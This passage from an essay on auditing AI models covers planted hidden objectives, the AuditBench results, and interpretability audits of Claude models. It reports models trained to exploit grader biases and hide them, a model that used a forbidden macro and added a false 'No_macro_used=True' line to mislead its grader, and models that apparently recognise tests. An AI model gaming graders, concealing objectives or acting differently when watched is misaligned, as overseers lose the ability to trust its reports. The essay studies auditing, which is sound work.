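The result applies to auditors who receive a random sample of cases. An auditor who can choose the queries can place them inside the region, although with many features, some of these inputs may describe people who could not exist. The framework doesn't cover Shapley values, because they don't define a region or a rule. Pooled refusal letters with Shapley values would therefore need a different check, such as the four queries for A. Even explanations that pass the paper's test could mislead in other ways, and the paper describes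 passing as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

### Searching for a planted objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. The model's training data included fabricated research describing 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model learned to act on 47 of them without disclosing why.

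Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result is consistent with the argument for greater access, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered. The training data probably helped a great deal, since it contained documents that described the supposed biases.

Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents so they could repeat the game many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put a model's activations into words. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different sets of tools. The agent won only if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases.

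Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs but no training data found the model's hidden objective in 12 to 15% of attempts. Agents without NLAs found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but an auditor who misses the objective in at least 85% of attempts can't certify that a model has none. When agents could search the text from the model's first stage of training, they often found the fabricated documents almost at once, and NLAs gave no benefit.

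The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for these biases. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

### Black-box tools did better on a broader benchmark

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Further training taught the models not to confess.

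An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is more generous than most audits could afford to be. The table shows some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
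| Many answers begun for the model | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three successful tools need only black-box access. In each, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

White-box tools helped with some models. For one version that was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, but 15 audits succeeded with one of the black-box tools. In another case, the autoencoder gave the agent relevant evidence, features for programming-competition problems, but the agent didn't work out that the model was writing code to pass specific tests.

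The "honesty" tool was harmful because models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a model's confession as proof.

No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points for the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The advantage of black-box tools may also depend on the kind of flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. AuditBench did not include NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different scoring method, so the 58% and the 15% aren't comparable.

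### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used interpretability methods to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In the system card, its published report on testing the model, Anthropic names sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe what NLAs added to the audit.

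An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where it replied in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the only plausible clue, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to four other languages, while references to unrelated languages stayed near zero.

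The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good corroboration of the descriptions, because they led to a specific prediction about data that exists independently of the NLA. Retraining without those examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the switching.

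In another case, the auditors rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and that these features outweighed the calculator's result.

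The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The graph confirms the early calculation but provides little evidence about deception, so that part of the conclusion depends mostly on the NLA.

### Whether the model knew it was being tested

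A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. To look for unspoken recognition, the auditors took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model read their NLA descriptions. They counted a response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although its written output never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations on Claude's website. It was 4% (2 of 50) in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, and both of those conversations were about designing tests.

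Nobody can observe directly what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as it should:

- It was generally higher in tests than in real use.
- It rose when they altered the activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they altered them the other way.
- It never rose when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, though several of the differences were too small to be reliable.

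These checks support comparisons of how recognisable different tests are, but they don't show that the model recognised exactly 16% of them. Counting a response as aware when the reader flags any one of its 50 descriptions is an arbitrary rule. If the reader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as aware by mistake. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly.

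### Later system cards

During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are short stored programs. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The auditors later applied an NLA to the transcript. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead the grader, while the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

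Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false. The NLA added a claim about intent, which matters more to an auditor and is harder to verify. A useful follow-up would be to tell the model that nobody will grade the task and see whether it still adds the line.

*Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that interpretability methods regularly found signs of rule-breaking and concealment during misconduct, even when the written reasoning had none. The audit found no coherent misaligned goals. But a 24-hour round of testing, done before Anthropic's staff could use the model as an agent, missed the most concerning behaviour.

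This evidence isn't very independent. Anthropic trained the models, built the NLAs from copies of them, used other Claude models to grade the descriptions and decided what to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the audits of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview without access to those models' activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLA checks for unspoken test awareness in future audits. An outside auditor with de facto white-box access could run the same checks without taking a copy of the model.

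### Machine-generated evidence in court

Suppose B sues the lender, and the lender offers a printout of Shapley values to show that the branch code played no part in its decision to refuse her. If an expert presents the printout in a US federal court, the judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the testimony to help the court, rest on sufficient data, and apply reliable methods reliably to the case. To assess reliability, judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method and what its known or potential error rate is.

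The lender may avoid that examination by offering the printout without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would prevent this by applying Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence that would have to meet them if a witness gave it. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended on 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force. New rules also need approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block them. On the normal timetable, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

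Under either rule, the lender would have to be careful about which error rate it gave. It could calculate the sampling error of its Shapley values, but that is not the error rate of the conclusion that the branch code played no part, since a feature can have a Shapley value of 0 and still affect the network's output. B's lawyer could ask for a more direct test, in which the lender rescores B's application with each of the other branch codes.

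Missing records can also count against the party that should have kept them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts already deal with unavailable information in several ways, including drawing inferences against whoever could have provided it. If the lender had deleted the model version it used to refuse B, a judge might not accept the deletion as a reason to trust the lender's account.

### The case for logs and behavioural tests

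Some people think that auditors should focus on records and behaviour instead of explanations. Auditors can use a log to establish that version 3.2 received B's income as 0.5 and her savings as 0.25, returned a score of 1 and refused her because the threshold was 1.5. They don't have to interpret a heatmap or trust a label to establish this. The Regulatory Review argues that without such records, an inquiry depends on inference and narrative.

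Behavioural tests have a similar appeal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works for every type of model. Black-box access also lets auditors test situations that haven't occurred yet, which they can't do with logs. The AuditBench results support this, since the best tools only needed to send prompts and read the answers.

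Some kinds of discrimination appear only in aggregate statistics, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out. If the lender approved 60% of men and 50% of women with the same income and savings, an auditor would have reason to investigate even if every individual explanation looked sensible.

However, tests only cover the inputs somebody tries. If a flaw affects one input in 10,000, an auditor who sends 1,000 random queries has about a 90% chance of missing it. Casper and colleagues argue that studying a model's internals can provide evidence that a type of failure is absent, while black-box tests can only show that failures exist. Interpretability methods rarely support such a strong conclusion yet. But the findings on unspoken test awareness are a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

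Logs and tests can also leave the cause of a behavior unknown. A log would have recorded that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, and further tests would have shown how often it did so. The NLA's descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look for mistranslated training examples. This case strongly supports using explanations to generate hypotheses, but the researchers still needed the training records to confirm this one.

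An auditor could answer most questions about the lender's two-input network from logs and queries. Explanations are more useful when a decision has many possible causes and nobody knows which to test first. Even then, the auditor needs the log to know which model and input to explain.

Behavioural tests can also require data that the lender doesn't have. To compare how the network treats men and women, the auditor has to know which applicants are women. Even without that information, the network can use a proxy for it, such as shopping patterns. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would therefore allow organisations to collect protected characteristics, but only to check that the system works properly.
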